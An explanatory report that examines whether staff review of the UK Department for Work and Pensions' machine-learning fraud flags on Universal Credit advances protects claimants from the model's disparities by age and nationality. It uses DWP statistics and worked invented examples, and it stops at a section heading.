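# Human review of fraud flags at the UK Department for Work and Pensions: does it protect claimants from a biased model?

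## How a request for a Universal Credit advance is flagged and decided

Universal Credit is the main UK welfare payment for working-age people who are out of work or on a low income. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays it monthly, and new claimants wait several weeks for the first payment. Those who cannot cover rent or food in the meantime can ask for an advance. DWP uses a machine-learning model, the Advances model, to flag advance requests that may be fraudulent. Its own statistics show that the model flags some groups, including older people and non-UK nationals, far more often than others. DWP's main response is that the model only refers requests to staff, who decide each one.

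An advance is a loan of up to the claimant's estimated first payment, which DWP takes back out of later payments. Advances are one of the three main types of deduction in DWP's *Universal Credit deductions statistics June 2025 to May 2026* (2026). DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each on average, according to its fairness assessment of the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). About four in five went to people making a new claim and the rest to people moving over from another benefit. Because an advance is a loan, a refusal doesn't reduce what the claimant receives in the long run, but it leaves them without that cash in the weeks when no Universal Credit is coming in.

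Before the pandemic, every advance required a face-to-face meeting with a caseworker, according to DWP's data protection impact assessment for the model. DWP dropped the meetings during Covid-19, saw a jump in advances fraud, and came to rely on data-driven checks. It began using the model in 2021-22, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, a trade-press report on a National Audit Office (NAO) audit. The first public confirmation came in July 2022, when the legal charity Public Law Project (2022) drew attention to two paragraphs in the NAO's report on the department's accounts. The model was still running in August 2026, when the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, published its case summary *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

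### From claim data to a decision

DWP outlined the process in a December 2025 transparency record, which has the same title as its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. When a claimant asks for an advance, the Universal Credit system sends data from the claim to the model in real time. The model is a supervised binary classifier. Its developers trained it on past cases labelled as fraud or not fraud, to find which characteristics of a claim tend to go with the fraud label. For each new request, it estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent.

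In the impact assessment, DWP says that it trained the model on older claims that a fraud investigator had already judged, and it lists as a risk that such data may contain "socially constructed biases, inaccuracies and mistakes". In the later transparency record, it describes the training labels less precisely, as historic outcomes of advances. If those outcomes include staff decisions on requests that the model had flagged, then an honest request that someone wrongly refused would be used to train the model as an example of fraud. DWP does not make clear in the record whether they do. It also withholds the model's architecture, training data and scale of use, under the section of the Freedom of Information Act that protects law enforcement.

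Requests that score above a threshold go to DWP staff for review, according to Counsel (2025), a magazine for barristers. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also sends more honest claimants for checking. The transparency record does not include the threshold. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model scores almost a million requests a year. That is fewer than the 1.4 million advances paid, so the model probably does not score every request.

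A high score flags a request for referral, which means DWP sends it to a member of staff, the reviewer, for checking. The reviewer looks at what DWP calls "all available and relevant information" and approves or declines the advance before any money goes out. Reviewers do not see the score, and some of the requests they receive are low-risk ones that DWP mixes in at random as controls.

The system automatically approves most requests, because neither the model nor any other fraud control flags them, and the claimant typically has the money the same day. The department's statement that there is "always a human intervention and decision" therefore covers the requests that the model refers, but not these automatic approvals. This exception does claimants no harm, because they get the outcome they asked for.

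When a reviewer approves a referred request, DWP starts the payment. It reports a median delay of one day for these cases, so half of the approved requests were delayed by a day or less, but the median does not show how long the slowest took.

If the reviewer declines, the person gets no advance, but the refusal has limits:

- The same person can make another request.
- DWP decides separately whether the person is entitled to Universal Credit, and a declined advance does not automatically sink the claim.
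- The model does not affect when the first regular payment arrives.
- The claimant can appeal "as standard", in the words of the transparency record. There is no special procedure for requests that the model picked out.

The right to ask again may help claimants less than it seems to. The data behind the fairness assessment include people with more than one scored request, so the same model can score a second request, and if nothing in the claim has changed, there is little reason to expect a very different score. Appeals are also limited because reviewers do not know which referrals came from the model, so a claimant who wants to challenge the flag itself is unlikely to learn of it from them.

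DWP distinguishes a referral from a fraud investigation. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the process above, in which the Advances model sends requests to a reviewer, who checks them before payment. But DWP blurs the distinction in its fairness assessment, where it describes the requests that reviewers refuse as "confirmed to be fraudulent by a human decision maker", although the process it sets out includes no investigation.

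Reviewers reject few requests in absolute terms. Schofield (2025), the department's permanent secretary at the time, wrote in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to the committee's chair, that over three years staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests identified by the model, or about 2,300 a year. He put the direct saving at less than £5 million. For comparison, he cited a 2020 NAO finding of around 100,000 fraudulent advances in 18 months. He wrote that the department's controls as a whole had prevented far more fraud than the model stopped directly. He also acknowledged that DWP does not run random checks to measure what proportion of requests is fraudulent, and instead infers the level from its wider fraud statistics.

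### Three routes to a check

The Advances model is one of several ways a Universal Credit claimant can come under suspicion. Journalists and claimants often confuse them, partly because one DWP unit, the Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, has been involved in all three main ones. The unit owns the Advances model. When the model flags a claimant, the only action the reviewer can take against them is to decline the loan.

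The second route runs through teams that deal with whole claims. DWP set up the Risk Review Team in May 2020 to act on cases that the intelligence service had marked as "a high fraud risk", according to a Commons debate on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records. The team could suspend a claim, stopping a person's payments while it checked their entitlement. By December 2021 it had suspended 149,057 of the 3,761,761 claims made since its creation, or 3.96%, according to a ministerial answer in *Social Security Benefits* (Parallel Parliament, 2021). Stevens (2022) reported in *Risky business*, for the Child Poverty Action Group, that some suspensions lasted for months.

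Later documents use the name Enhanced Review Team, and a benefits adviser posting on the forum rightsnet (2024) treated the two names as referring to the same team. The NAO, in a passage that a minister quoted in Parallel Parliament, described the Enhanced Review Team as checking high-risk claims in detail "before they go into payment". Under DWP's staff guidance, *Suspending Universal Credit*, new claims cannot be suspended because there is no payment yet to stop. But a new claimant could still be declined an advance and, through a separate process, have the whole claim held up for checking in the same few weeks.

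It is less clear how the second route selects cases. In a legal letter on behalf of the Work Rights Centre, a charity, Public Law Project (2024) said the charity understood that DWP gives whole claims a risk score based on undisclosed factors, with the help of automated processes that include machine learning. A year later, DWP stated in the fairness assessment that the Advances model was the only machine-learning model it had deployed at scale. If both are right, DWP scores whole claims mostly with other techniques, or with machine learning on a smaller scale.

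Targeted Case Review, the third route, covers people who already receive Universal Credit. Stevens explains in *DWP's Targeted Case Review* that it grew out of the pandemic, when DWP relaxed its checks on new claims and later re-examined 900,000 awards that the intelligence service had identified as the riskiest. The programme began in February 2022 with seven agents and involved 3,100 DWP staff by April 2024, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. Its agents look for claims that are incorrect for any reason, including honest mistakes. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing a machine-learning model to help choose which claims to review. DWP said, as it does for advances, that staff make the decisions.

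The department also uses checks outside these three routes. In October 2026, for example, it began requiring banks to flag accounts that may break the eligibility rules, as announced in DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*. But most of the evidence about flags and human review in Universal Credit comes from a single route at a time and does not transfer easily to the others. The published fairness statistics cover only advances. The accounts of people left without income for months come mainly from the risk teams, so they are poor evidence about what happens after the Advances model refers a request.

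### What the rates measure

An invented example shows how the terms in DWP's statistics relate to each other. Suppose 1,000 people ask for an advance, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and the model refers 60 of them.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Referred by the model | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Refused by a reviewer | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Approved by a reviewer | 30 | 15 | 45 |

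A relative likelihood is one group's rate divided by the rate of a comparison group, for which DWP uses the group with the most requests. If the model refers 5% of group A, the comparison group, and 10% of group B, the relative likelihood of referral for group B is 10 divided by 5, or 2. A value of 1 would mean equal rates. DWP calls a difference "notable" when the value is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

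The refusal rate is the share of the model's high-risk referrals that reviewers refuse. It is 25% in both groups, so the relative likelihood on this measure is 1. DWP calls a refused referral "correct" and would report that the model is equally accurate for A and B. Yet people in group B were twice as likely to be checked and then cleared. Of the same 60 referrals, reviewers cleared 15 from the 200 people in group B (7.5%) and 30 from the 800 in group A (3.75%).

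A false positive is an honest request that the model refers as high risk. Reviewers can't count false positives exactly because they don't know for certain which requests were fraudulent. If 12 of the 60 referred requests were fraudulent, the other 48 were false positives. If the reviewers refused all 12 fraudulent requests, they also refused three honest ones. The protection that human review gave is the proportion of wrongly flagged people whom the reviewers cleared, in this case 45 of 48.

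The three wrongful refusals do not appear in DWP's figures, because DWP counts every refusal as a correct referral, whether or not the reviewer was right. If the reviewers were more suspicious and turned down another 15 honest claimants, only 30 of the 48 honest claimants would be cleared, but the refusal rate would rise from 25% to 50% and the model would seem twice as good at finding fraud.

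## What the department claims for human review

For years, DWP has answered criticism of the Advances model in much the same way, by saying that a member of staff makes the decision. It first gave this as a reason why a rule about automated decisions did not apply to the model, and later as a reason to think that the model treats people fairly.

### From "significant human involvement" to "ultimate safeguard"

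DWP uses human review for a legal purpose in its data protection impact assessment, a form that sets out a project's privacy risks. One part of the form applies only to automated decisions, meaning those that involve no human and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. DWP wrote that the Advances model did not make such decisions because there was "significant human involvement". It referred back to that involvement in answering the next three questions, about how the decision affects people, how DWP tells them about it, and how they can have a human look at it again.

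The data protection officer's team, which advises DWP on these forms, was more cautious. It wrote that the model's output could delay an advance or lead to a refusal, so the model had to be accurate and DWP should keep testing it for bias. The team did not treat human review as a reason to worry less about the model. The form probably predates June 2023, because it lists adding AI to DWP's privacy policy as a future step, and by then a minister had told Parliament that the policy already covered it.

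That minister, Tom Pursglove, was replying to an MP who had asked whether DWP would publish details of the algorithms it was trialling on advances. He refused, saying fraudsters could use the information, and he would not publish the trial results either. But he said that "we do not use algorithms to make decisions regarding fraudulent claims" and that humans always made those decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2023).

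In March 2024 another MP asked which of nine DWP systems and teams, including the Advances model, relied on AI or algorithms. The minister Paul Maynard answered in April without going through the list. According to the UK Parliament record, he said that machine learning finds patterns that could suggest fraud or error so that teams such as the Enhanced Review Team can review the claims, and that a human caseworker makes "the final decision on benefit entitlement". That assurance does not cover refusing an advance or suspending a claim while DWP checks it, because neither is a decision on entitlement. Staff may well make those decisions too, but Maynard did not say so.

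DWP first published the differences between groups in detail in its fairness assessment of July 2025, where it called human review the "ultimate safeguard". The first of its four reasons for keeping the model was a set of safeguards, above all the human decision, that it said protect legitimate claimants "irrespective of protected characteristics", the traits such as age, race and sex that the Equality Act covers. DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination or unfair treatment.

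Besides human review, DWP supported this conclusion by arguing that the model finds fraud about three times as well as random selection, that payments to legitimate claimants are barely delayed, and that for some characteristics a group's referral and refusal rates move in the same direction. It also promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. That promise is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of its defence, because if reviewers removed all the unfairness, the only reason to retrain would be efficiency.

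In its December 2025 transparency record, DWP repeated the safeguards almost word for word and added that a human makes "all payment decisions", which overlooks the automatic approvals. It entered "N/A" in the field for required training. It may have meant only that reviewers do not operate the model, but the entry leaves the public with no account of how DWP prepares the reviewers on whom its main safeguard depends. A spokesperson told Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, that "real people always make the final call".

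### The argument in seven steps

DWP does not set out its reasoning in one place, but its statements fit together like this:

1. The model only refers requests. It cannot refuse one.
2. A reviewer looks at all the available and relevant information and decides.
3. The reviewer does not see the risk score and does not know that the model made the referral.
4. DWP mixes control-group referrals in with the high-risk ones.
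5. The reviewer's judgement therefore does not carry the model's bias.
6. A referral costs a legitimate claimant little.
7. A biased referral therefore does no unfair harm.

DWP says most of this outright, but the two steps that contain the word "therefore" are inferences. DWP comes closest to the claim about the reviewer's judgement when it says that the mix of cases is there "to mitigate against human bias". Human bias is a different problem from the model's bias. A reviewer who expects fraud may see it where there is none, and hiding the score may help with that. The model's bias is in which claimants it sends for review, and hiding information from the reviewer doesn't change that selection.

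The final step is also stronger than anything DWP has written. "Minimal concerns" allows for a small amount of unfairness. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it depends heavily on the claim that a referral does people little harm.

### How blinding and control cases work

DWP hides the fraud score and its source from reviewers because they could sway the decision, a practice called blinding. A reviewer who saw a fraud probability of 92% beside a request from someone who had recently changed address might see the new address as a warning sign rather than an ordinary house move. This tendency to give a machine's output too much weight is called automation bias. Without the score, a reviewer who wants to refuse the request has to find the reason in the claim itself.

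If every request in the queue were high-risk, reviewers would soon realise that something had already marked out each person as suspicious, even with the score hidden. They might then look for evidence that confirmed the suspicion and overlook the rest. To guard against this confirmation bias, DWP adds a random sample of requests that the model scored as low-risk. These control cases also show how much fraud the model misses. Without them, DWP would have little chance of noticing fraud among the requests that the system approves automatically.

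How much the control cases do to protect claimants depends on how many there are, and DWP does not publish their share of the queue. An invented example shows why the share matters. Suppose that the model refers 5% of requests, that 20% of those are fraudulent, and that 1% of all the others are. The chance that a request picked at random is fraudulent is then about 2%. For a request in the reviewer's queue, the chance depends on the mix:

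| Share of control cases in the queue | Chance that a request in the queue is fraudulent |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 10% | 18.1% |
| 50% | 10.5% |
| 90% | 2.9% |

If one in ten requests in the review queue is a control, a reviewer who knows nothing else about a request can still infer that it is about nine times as likely to be fraudulent as an ordinary one. If half are controls, it is still five times as likely. Controls remove the suspicion only if they make up nearly the whole queue, and then staff spend most of their time on requests that gave no cause for concern.

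DWP's published description does not make clear what share of the review queue is high-risk. To measure performance, DWP combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions" in one random sample, and it reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective as that sample. If half the sample were high-risk and DWP simply counted the refusals, the figure could not exceed 2, because the high-risk half alone would give the sample at least half the refusal rate found among high-risk requests. DWP must therefore have either weighted the results or sampled the same fraction of high-risk and low-risk requests. In either case, the sample is only part of the queue, because reviewers also receive the rest of the high-risk referrals.

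The mix of claimants in the queue can also influence a reviewer. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, group B made 20% of the requests but accounted for a third of the referrals. Someone who works through those referrals every day may come to see membership of group B as a warning sign without ever seeing a score. Control cases weaken this effect because a random sample of low-risk requests is more representative of all claimants, but again only in proportion to their number.

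Blinding does not hide the claimant's details from reviewers either. DWP has assured the IMA that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model. But reviewers work from all the relevant information, and DWP holds each claimant's nationality, which it used in the fairness analysis. A reviewer may therefore see a claimant's nationality even though the model does not use it.

Blinding protects claimants from reviewers who trust the model too much, but it also prevents reviewers from distrusting the model when they have good reason to. DWP knows from its own analysis that the model refers claimants aged 55 and over more often than younger people, and that reviewers refuse a smaller share of those referrals. A reviewer who knew that the model had referred a 60-year-old's request could take this into account and be slower to suspect fraud, but blinded reviewers don't know which requests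 the model referred.

Reviewers never see the score, so it is reasonable to believe that it does not sway them. It is much less clear that the referral itself has no effect. DWP could test this by varying the share of control cases in the queue and checking whether reviewers refuse similar requests more often when there are fewer controls. DWP reports no such test in the fairness assessment.

### Human decisions can still leave an unequal burden

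In its statements, DWP conflates two conclusions, that no machine refuses anyone and that no group bears an unfair burden. The first can be true when the second is false, even if the reviewers never make a mistake.

Suppose groups X and Y each make 10,000 requests, and 100 in each group are fraudulent. The model refers all the fraudulent requests, but also refers 100 honest requests from X and 500 from Y. The reviewers refuse every fraudulent request and approve every honest one.

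| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Honest requests | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Fraudulent requests | 100 | 100 |
| Referred by the model | 200 | 600 |
| Refused by a reviewer | 100 | 100 |
| Honest people checked and cleared | 100 (1.0%) | 500 (5.1%) |

A person decided every referred case, and no honest claimant lost an advance. But an honest person in group Y was five times as likely to be checked as one in group X, even though fraud was equally common in both groups. DWP's figures show a similar pattern for claimants aged 55 and over, with more referrals and a lower refusal rate than in the comparison group.

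A reviewer can stop the model's mistake from becoming a wrongful refusal, and an appeal can reverse the refusal if the reviewer gets it wrong. But the model selects claimants for checks before a reviewer opens their cases, and approving a request does not undo the check. A cleared claimant also has no refusal to appeal against. Only the people who run the model can make claimants' chances of being checked more equal, by retraining it, changing the threshold or selecting cases in another way.

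DWP argues that checking everybody would add steps for every legitimate claimant. In the example, it would mean checking 9,900 honest people in each group, so even group Y is far better off with the model. This is a good argument for checking fewer people, but it does not justify checking one group more than another. A model that referred 300 honest people from each group would check the same total and spread the burden evenly. DWP also says it does not know whether an effective model could have identical disparities in referrals and refusals at all times. That is a fair point about perfect equality, but it does not show that the present gaps are as small as they could be.

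DWP also points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may resemble honest requests from a particular group. That could explain why the model refers more people from the group, and DWP is right that it would not mean the group's members are more dishonest. But they still bear the burden of being checked when someone else's fraud looks like their claim.

DWP also claims that a check places little burden on legitimate claimants, citing a median delay of one day. But it calculated that median only from requests that reviewers approved, which leaves out honest people whom reviewers wrongly refused. The claim that legitimate claimants lose about a day therefore holds only if reviewers rarely refuse them, so DWP cannot use the short delay as separate evidence that the reviewers are reliable. DWP does not break the median down by age or nationality, which would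 show whether some groups wait longer.

If delays are short and wrongful refusals are few, the unfairness in each case is small but not zero. How much it matters depends on how many people the model wrongly refers and how urgently they need the money.

### The written answer of October 2026

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked for figures that would help to test these claims: the number of referrals by AI models in each year since 2023, the proportion that DWP had upheld, and the referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The minister, Lilian Greenwood, gave none of them. She replied that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to the UK Parliament record. The rest of her answer was about DWP's wider work against fraud, including its savings target of £14.6 billion and up to 3,000 extra counter-fraud staff.

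The sentence is probably true, but only because of three of its words:

- **Claims.** The Advances model scores requests for advances, and DWP treats the claim for Universal Credit as a separate matter.
- **Investigation.** A reviewer who checks a request before payment is not carrying out a fraud investigation. Nor is an agent in Targeted Case Review, which Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes as a check on whether people get the correct amount. It can find that DWP pays someone too little.
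- **Directly.** If a reviewer looked at a request and then passed it to investigators, the model would have referred it only indirectly.

Greenwood's answer is therefore compatible with what Maynard had told Parliament in 2024, that machine learning picks out claims for teams to review. DWP's usual position is that the model refers people and staff decide, but someone who read only Greenwood's answer could easily conclude that no model refers anyone to staff.

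The wording also allowed DWP to avoid giving numbers, although it had already published some of what Spencer wanted. The fairness assessment includes relative rates of referral and refusal by age for 2024-25, and the previous permanent secretary had told MPs that staff rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years. Greenwood mentioned neither. DWP would have found it harder to avoid a question about how many advance requests the Advances model had sent to staff for review.

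### Extending the argument to Targeted Case Review

DWP now uses the same defence for a model that affects existing payments. Officials had already told the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee in 2023 about plans to use AI to choose cases for Targeted Case Review, according to Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias*. Jonathan Djanogly MP asked why DWP was spending the money when the reviews found errors in about 30% of claims, the same as a random sample. Neil Couling, the official in charge, said that AI could achieve a higher "hit rate" and that he was resisting pressure to go faster. DWP accepted that the AI showed bias but said it was at an early stage of learning.

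By November 2026 DWP was testing a machine-learning model within the programme. Sarah Healey, the permanent secretary, said it would help officials prioritise cases and that human judgement would remain central, IBTimes UK reported. The model would not decide whether to change someone's payments or close their claim. She also said the test would run under existing safeguards and equality standards, and that DWP would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

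The parts of the argument about who decides carry over easily, but blinding is harder to apply. Every agent in Targeted Case Review knows that the programme looks for claims that are likely to be wrong, so they would still suspect a claim if its score were hidden. It is also unclear whether the "existing safeguards" include control cases. The test could provide them, because some claims would still come from the older selection methods. If agents did not know which claims the model had chosen, DWP could compare how often they found errors in each set and how often they checked people whose claims turned out to be correct.

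The claim that a referral does little harm needs new evidence for Targeted Case Reviews. A reviewer of an advance decides on a one-off loan before DWP pays it, whereas a Targeted Case Review can lead to a cut in someone's regular income or the end of their claim. DWP's one-day median measures only how quickly approved advances reached claimants, not what an honest person loses when a model selects them for a review.

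## What the department's figures show about referrals and refusals

DWP says that its reviewers protect claimants from unfair treatment by the model. Its fairness assessment gives rates for both the model's referrals and the reviewers' refusals, so readers can compare the gap between two groups before and after review. Review removes a large part of the gap for claimants aged 55 to 65 but almost none of it for non-UK nationals. Both results depend on DWP's decision to treat every refusal as correct.

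### How DWP compared the groups

An earlier DWP analysis, in February 2024, found statistically significant differences in both referrals and outcomes for every characteristic it looked at (age, disability, marital status and nationality), according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Public Law Project obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request, but DWP had redacted the details, so readers could not tell which age groups were worse off or whether the model picked out disabled people more or less often than others. DWP reported no "immediate concerns" about unfair treatment, partly because a human always makes the decision, and planned to repeat the analysis every quarter. Neil Couling, the senior official responsible for fraud, promised MPs that analysts who did not run the system would oversee this work, as reported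 in The Stack's *dont worry about machine learning bias dwp tells concerned mps*.

The fairness assessment of July 2025 reported the size of the gaps. It covers requests that the model scored between 1 April 2024 and 31 March 2025. If a claimant made more than one request, DWP chose one at random so that people with many requests would not distort the rates. The results therefore describe the chance that the model flags a single request. A claimant who makes more than one request has a higher chance of being flagged at least once in the year.

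DWP calculated relative likelihoods for both referrals and refusals, and used 95% confidence intervals to rule out chance. Even a trivial gap can pass that test in a large dataset, so DWP also applied what it calls the "four-fifths rule", under which a difference is "notable" if the relative likelihood falls outside 0.80 to 1.25. It published the results of both tests for every group, but not the intervals, the number of requests or the underlying rates.

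Age is the only protected characteristic in the analysis. Claimants can skip the equality questions on the Universal Credit form, and DWP uses the answers only when at least 70% of people have responded. Fewer than 70% of the people the model flagged had done so, so there are no results for race, sex or religion. DWP also used its records to analyse nationality, whether the claim is from a couple, and whether the claimant has reported an illness, but it warns that none of these can stand in for a protected characteristic. It could not test combinations of protected characteristics, such as age and race, so a gap found for one characteristic may partly reflect another.

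### The gaps in referrals and refusals

| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood of correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16-24 | Aged 35-44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25-34 | Aged 35-44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45-54 | Aged 35-44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55-65 | Aged 35-44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35-44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
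| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every difference is statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals. The model was more than twice as likely to refer their requests as those of UK nationals, and reviewers refused about the same share of both.

The figure of 49.24 calls for caution because people aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the requests in the data. They can usually get Universal Credit only through a partner or by moving over from tax credits. The model may have treated an unusual age as a warning sign, but DWP does not explain the result. The pattern for ages 55 to 65 is similar and is based on more requests.

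DWP calls a result "good" when the model refers a group more often and reviewers also refuse more of its referrals, because the model's referrals then seem to track fraud. It says the same when both ratios in the table are below 1. It therefore rated the results for couples and for people with a reported illness as good, but took the results for claimants aged 45 and over as a sign that the model was not working as well as it should.

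Checking only whether groups referred more often are also refused more often is a weak test. If the model referred each group in proportion to the fraud it caught there, reviewers would refuse the same share of referrals in every group, and the ratio for correct referrals would be close to 1. The model refers couples 17% less often than single people, but reviewers refuse their referrals 76% less often, a ratio of 0.24. By this standard, the model targets couples much less accurately than people aged 55 to 65, a group for whom DWP promised to retrain it.

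The same standard offers a defence of the nationality gap. If reviewers refuse an equal share of referrals from UK and non-UK nationals, the model may be finding more fraud among requests that appear to come from non-UK nationals. DWP supports this defence in one passage of the assessment, where it describes the two refusal rates as "equivalent". It weakens the defence in another, where it lists non-UK nationals among the groups with a "reduced likelihood" of correct referral and promises to retrain the model for them too.

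Equal refusal rates would not show that the model is unbiased, even if reviewers never made a mistake. Suppose that UK and non-UK nationals make the same number of requests, and the model refers 100 from UK nationals, each with a 10% chance of being fraudulent. It refers 227 from non-UK nationals, of which 10 are obvious frauds and the other 217 each have about a 5.5% chance of being fraudulent. Reviewers would refuse about 10% of each group, but the model would have referred most of the non-UK nationals at a lower risk of fraud than anyone in the UK group.

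According to IBTimes UK, the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, said that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. DWP's table supports this for older people and non-UK nationals, but it also shows that the model was much less likely to refer people who had reported an illness. Reported illness is a wider category than disability in law, and the Lab may have had other tools in mind, so the table neither supports nor disproves the claim about disabled people.

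### What review does to a gap

Multiplying the referral ratio by the refusal ratio gives a group's relative chance of being flagged by the model and then refused by a reviewer. For claimants aged 55 to 65, this is 2.80 × 0.58, or about 1.62, so review substantially narrows the gap with the comparison group. For non-UK nationals, it is 2.27 × 0.97, or about 2.20, so review barely reduces the gap.

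The relative chance of being flagged and then cleared takes one more step, because it depends on how many referrals reviewers refuse in the first place. Call the referral ratio R, the correct-referral ratio c and the comparison group's refusal rate p. Reviewers clear a share 1 − p of the comparison group's referrals and a share 1 − cp of the other group's. The relative chance of being flagged and then cleared is therefore:

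R × (1 − cp) ÷ (1 − p)

DWP has not published p for any group, so the last two columns below use assumed values of 10% and 30% to show how much p matters. In reality, p would differ between groups such as UK nationals and single claimants.

| Group | Flagged | Flagged, then refused | Flagged, then cleared (p assumed 10%) | Flagged, then cleared (p assumed 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 2.20 | 2.28 | 2.30 |
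| Aged 16-24 | 1.67 | 2.02 | 1.63 | 1.52 |
| Aged 25-34 | 1.13 | 1.38 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Aged 45-54 | 1.35 | 1.16 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| Aged 55-65 | 2.80 | 1.62 | 2.93 | 3.30 |
| Aged 66 and over | 49.24 | about 11 | about 53 | about 65 |
| Couples | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Reported an illness | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Suppose the 35 to 44 and 55 to 65 age groups each make 100,000 requests, the model refers 1% of the younger group's requests, and reviewers refuse 10% of those referrals. Reviewers then get 1,000 requests from the younger group, refuse 100 and clear 900. They get 2,800 from the older group, refuse 5.8% (162) and clear 2,638. Older claimants are therefore 1.62 times as likely to be refused and 2.93 times as likely to be checked and cleared.

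For older people, the gap among cleared claimants is wider than the gap in referrals. Everyone the model flags is either refused or cleared, so the referral gap is a weighted average of the refusal gap and the gap among cleared claimants. If reviewers bring the refusal gap below the referral gap, the gap among cleared claimants must rise above it. Reviewers are right to clear people the model has wrongly flagged, but they can correct its excess referrals of older people only by turning them into extra checks on older people. Whether that matters much depends on how much a check affects a claimant, which DWP measures only as a median delay of one day.

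Review has the opposite effect for claimants aged 16 to 24, whose ratio rises from 1.67 at referral to 2.02 at refusal. If the refusals are right, reviewers are finding more fraud in this group and are not at fault for the wider gap. If some are wrong, review is adding to the group's disadvantage. The 25 to 34 age group shows a weakness in the four-fifths rule. DWP labelled both of this group's ratios, 1.13 and 1.22, "not notable", but their product is 1.38, well outside the band.

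The unknown refusal rate, p, matters most for couples. The model refers them less often than single people, but reviewers refuse so few of them that a request from a couple may still be more likely to end in a check that finds nothing. This happens if p is above about 21%, even though DWP classed the result for couples as good.

These products are approximate because DWP rounded its ratios. Even with unrounded ratios, multiplying them would be exact only if DWP used the same randomly chosen requests for both measures. Its description suggests that it did, but DWP does not say so explicitly.

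### When a refusal counts as proof

All of this assumes that the refusals were correct, as DWP does when it counts each one as a correct referral. The measure is circular, because DWP judges the model by the reviewers' decisions while relying on the same reviewers to protect claimants from it.

An invented example shows how reviewers' errors can make the model look more accurate than it is. The model refers 1,000 requests from each of two groups, and 100 in each are fraudulent. Reviewers catch all the fraud, but they also refuse 5% of the honest people in group A and 10% of those in group B, perhaps because people in group B find it harder to produce the documents reviewers want.

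| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Referred by the model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent and refused | 100 | 100 |
| Honest but refused | 45 | 90 |
| Refusal rate | 14.5% | 19.0% |

DWP would calculate a relative likelihood of correct referral of 1.31 for group B and report that the model was more accurate for that group. If the model also referred group B more often, both ratios would be above 1 and DWP would call the outcome good. But fraud was equally common among the people referred in both groups, and twice as many honest people were refused in group B.

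The 0.97 for non-UK nationals has the same weakness. The model's referrals may be as accurate for them as for UK nationals, or they may be less accurate, with reviewers making up the difference by wrongly refusing more non-UK nationals. Nothing in the assessment points to the second explanation, but DWP doesn't break down why reviewers refuse requests, so it remains possible. Reviewers may also miss some fraud among people aged 55 to 65 if they are slow to suspect them, in which case the 0.58 for that group would make the model look worse than it is.

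DWP leaves unclear whether the model's training data include reviewers' refusals. If they do, the errors can also feed back into the model. The 45 extra refusals in group B would become examples of fraud, and a model trained on them would give higher scores to requests that look like group B's. Reviewers would then receive more such requests and refuse honest ones at the same rate as before, adding more examples to the next version's training data. This could happen without anyone intending harm, and hiding the score from reviewers would not stop it.

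One of DWP's two answers is the control cases, which it includes to reduce bias among reviewers and to detect fraud that the model misses. Most low-risk requests are presumably honest, so a high refusal rate among them could also point to errors by reviewers. If reviewers refused low-risk requests from non-UK nationals more often than those from UK nationals, DWP would have reason to look more closely. But the same reviewers judge the control cases, so the controls alone cannot show whether such a gap comes from fraud the model missed or from reviewers' mistakes.

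DWP could tell the two apart by having a second person decide a sample of refused requests without knowing the first decision. It could also check how many of the people refused later had their Universal Credit claims accepted, which it should know because it decides entitlement separately. A high number would suggest wrongful refusals, although some fraud concerns only the advance. DWP reports neither check in the fairness assessment.

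DWP also retrains the model when its performance drops significantly or when a fairness assessment finds disparities. Retraining could work well for older claimants, because reviewers refuse a smaller share of their referrals. New outcome data would therefore include many older people whose requests were approved, and a retrained model should learn to refer fewer of them.

Retraining the model on review outcomes is a less promising remedy for the nationality gap. Reviewers refuse about the same share of referrals from UK and non-UK nationals, so the outcomes would do little to change the model. Removing nationality from the model would not help either, because DWP has assured the IMA that the model does not use it. The gap must therefore come from other details of the claim that differ between the groups. To close it, DWP would have to find and limit those details, or train the model to keep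 the gap small even if that made it less accurate, but it has not announced either step.

### What "2.9 times more effective" means

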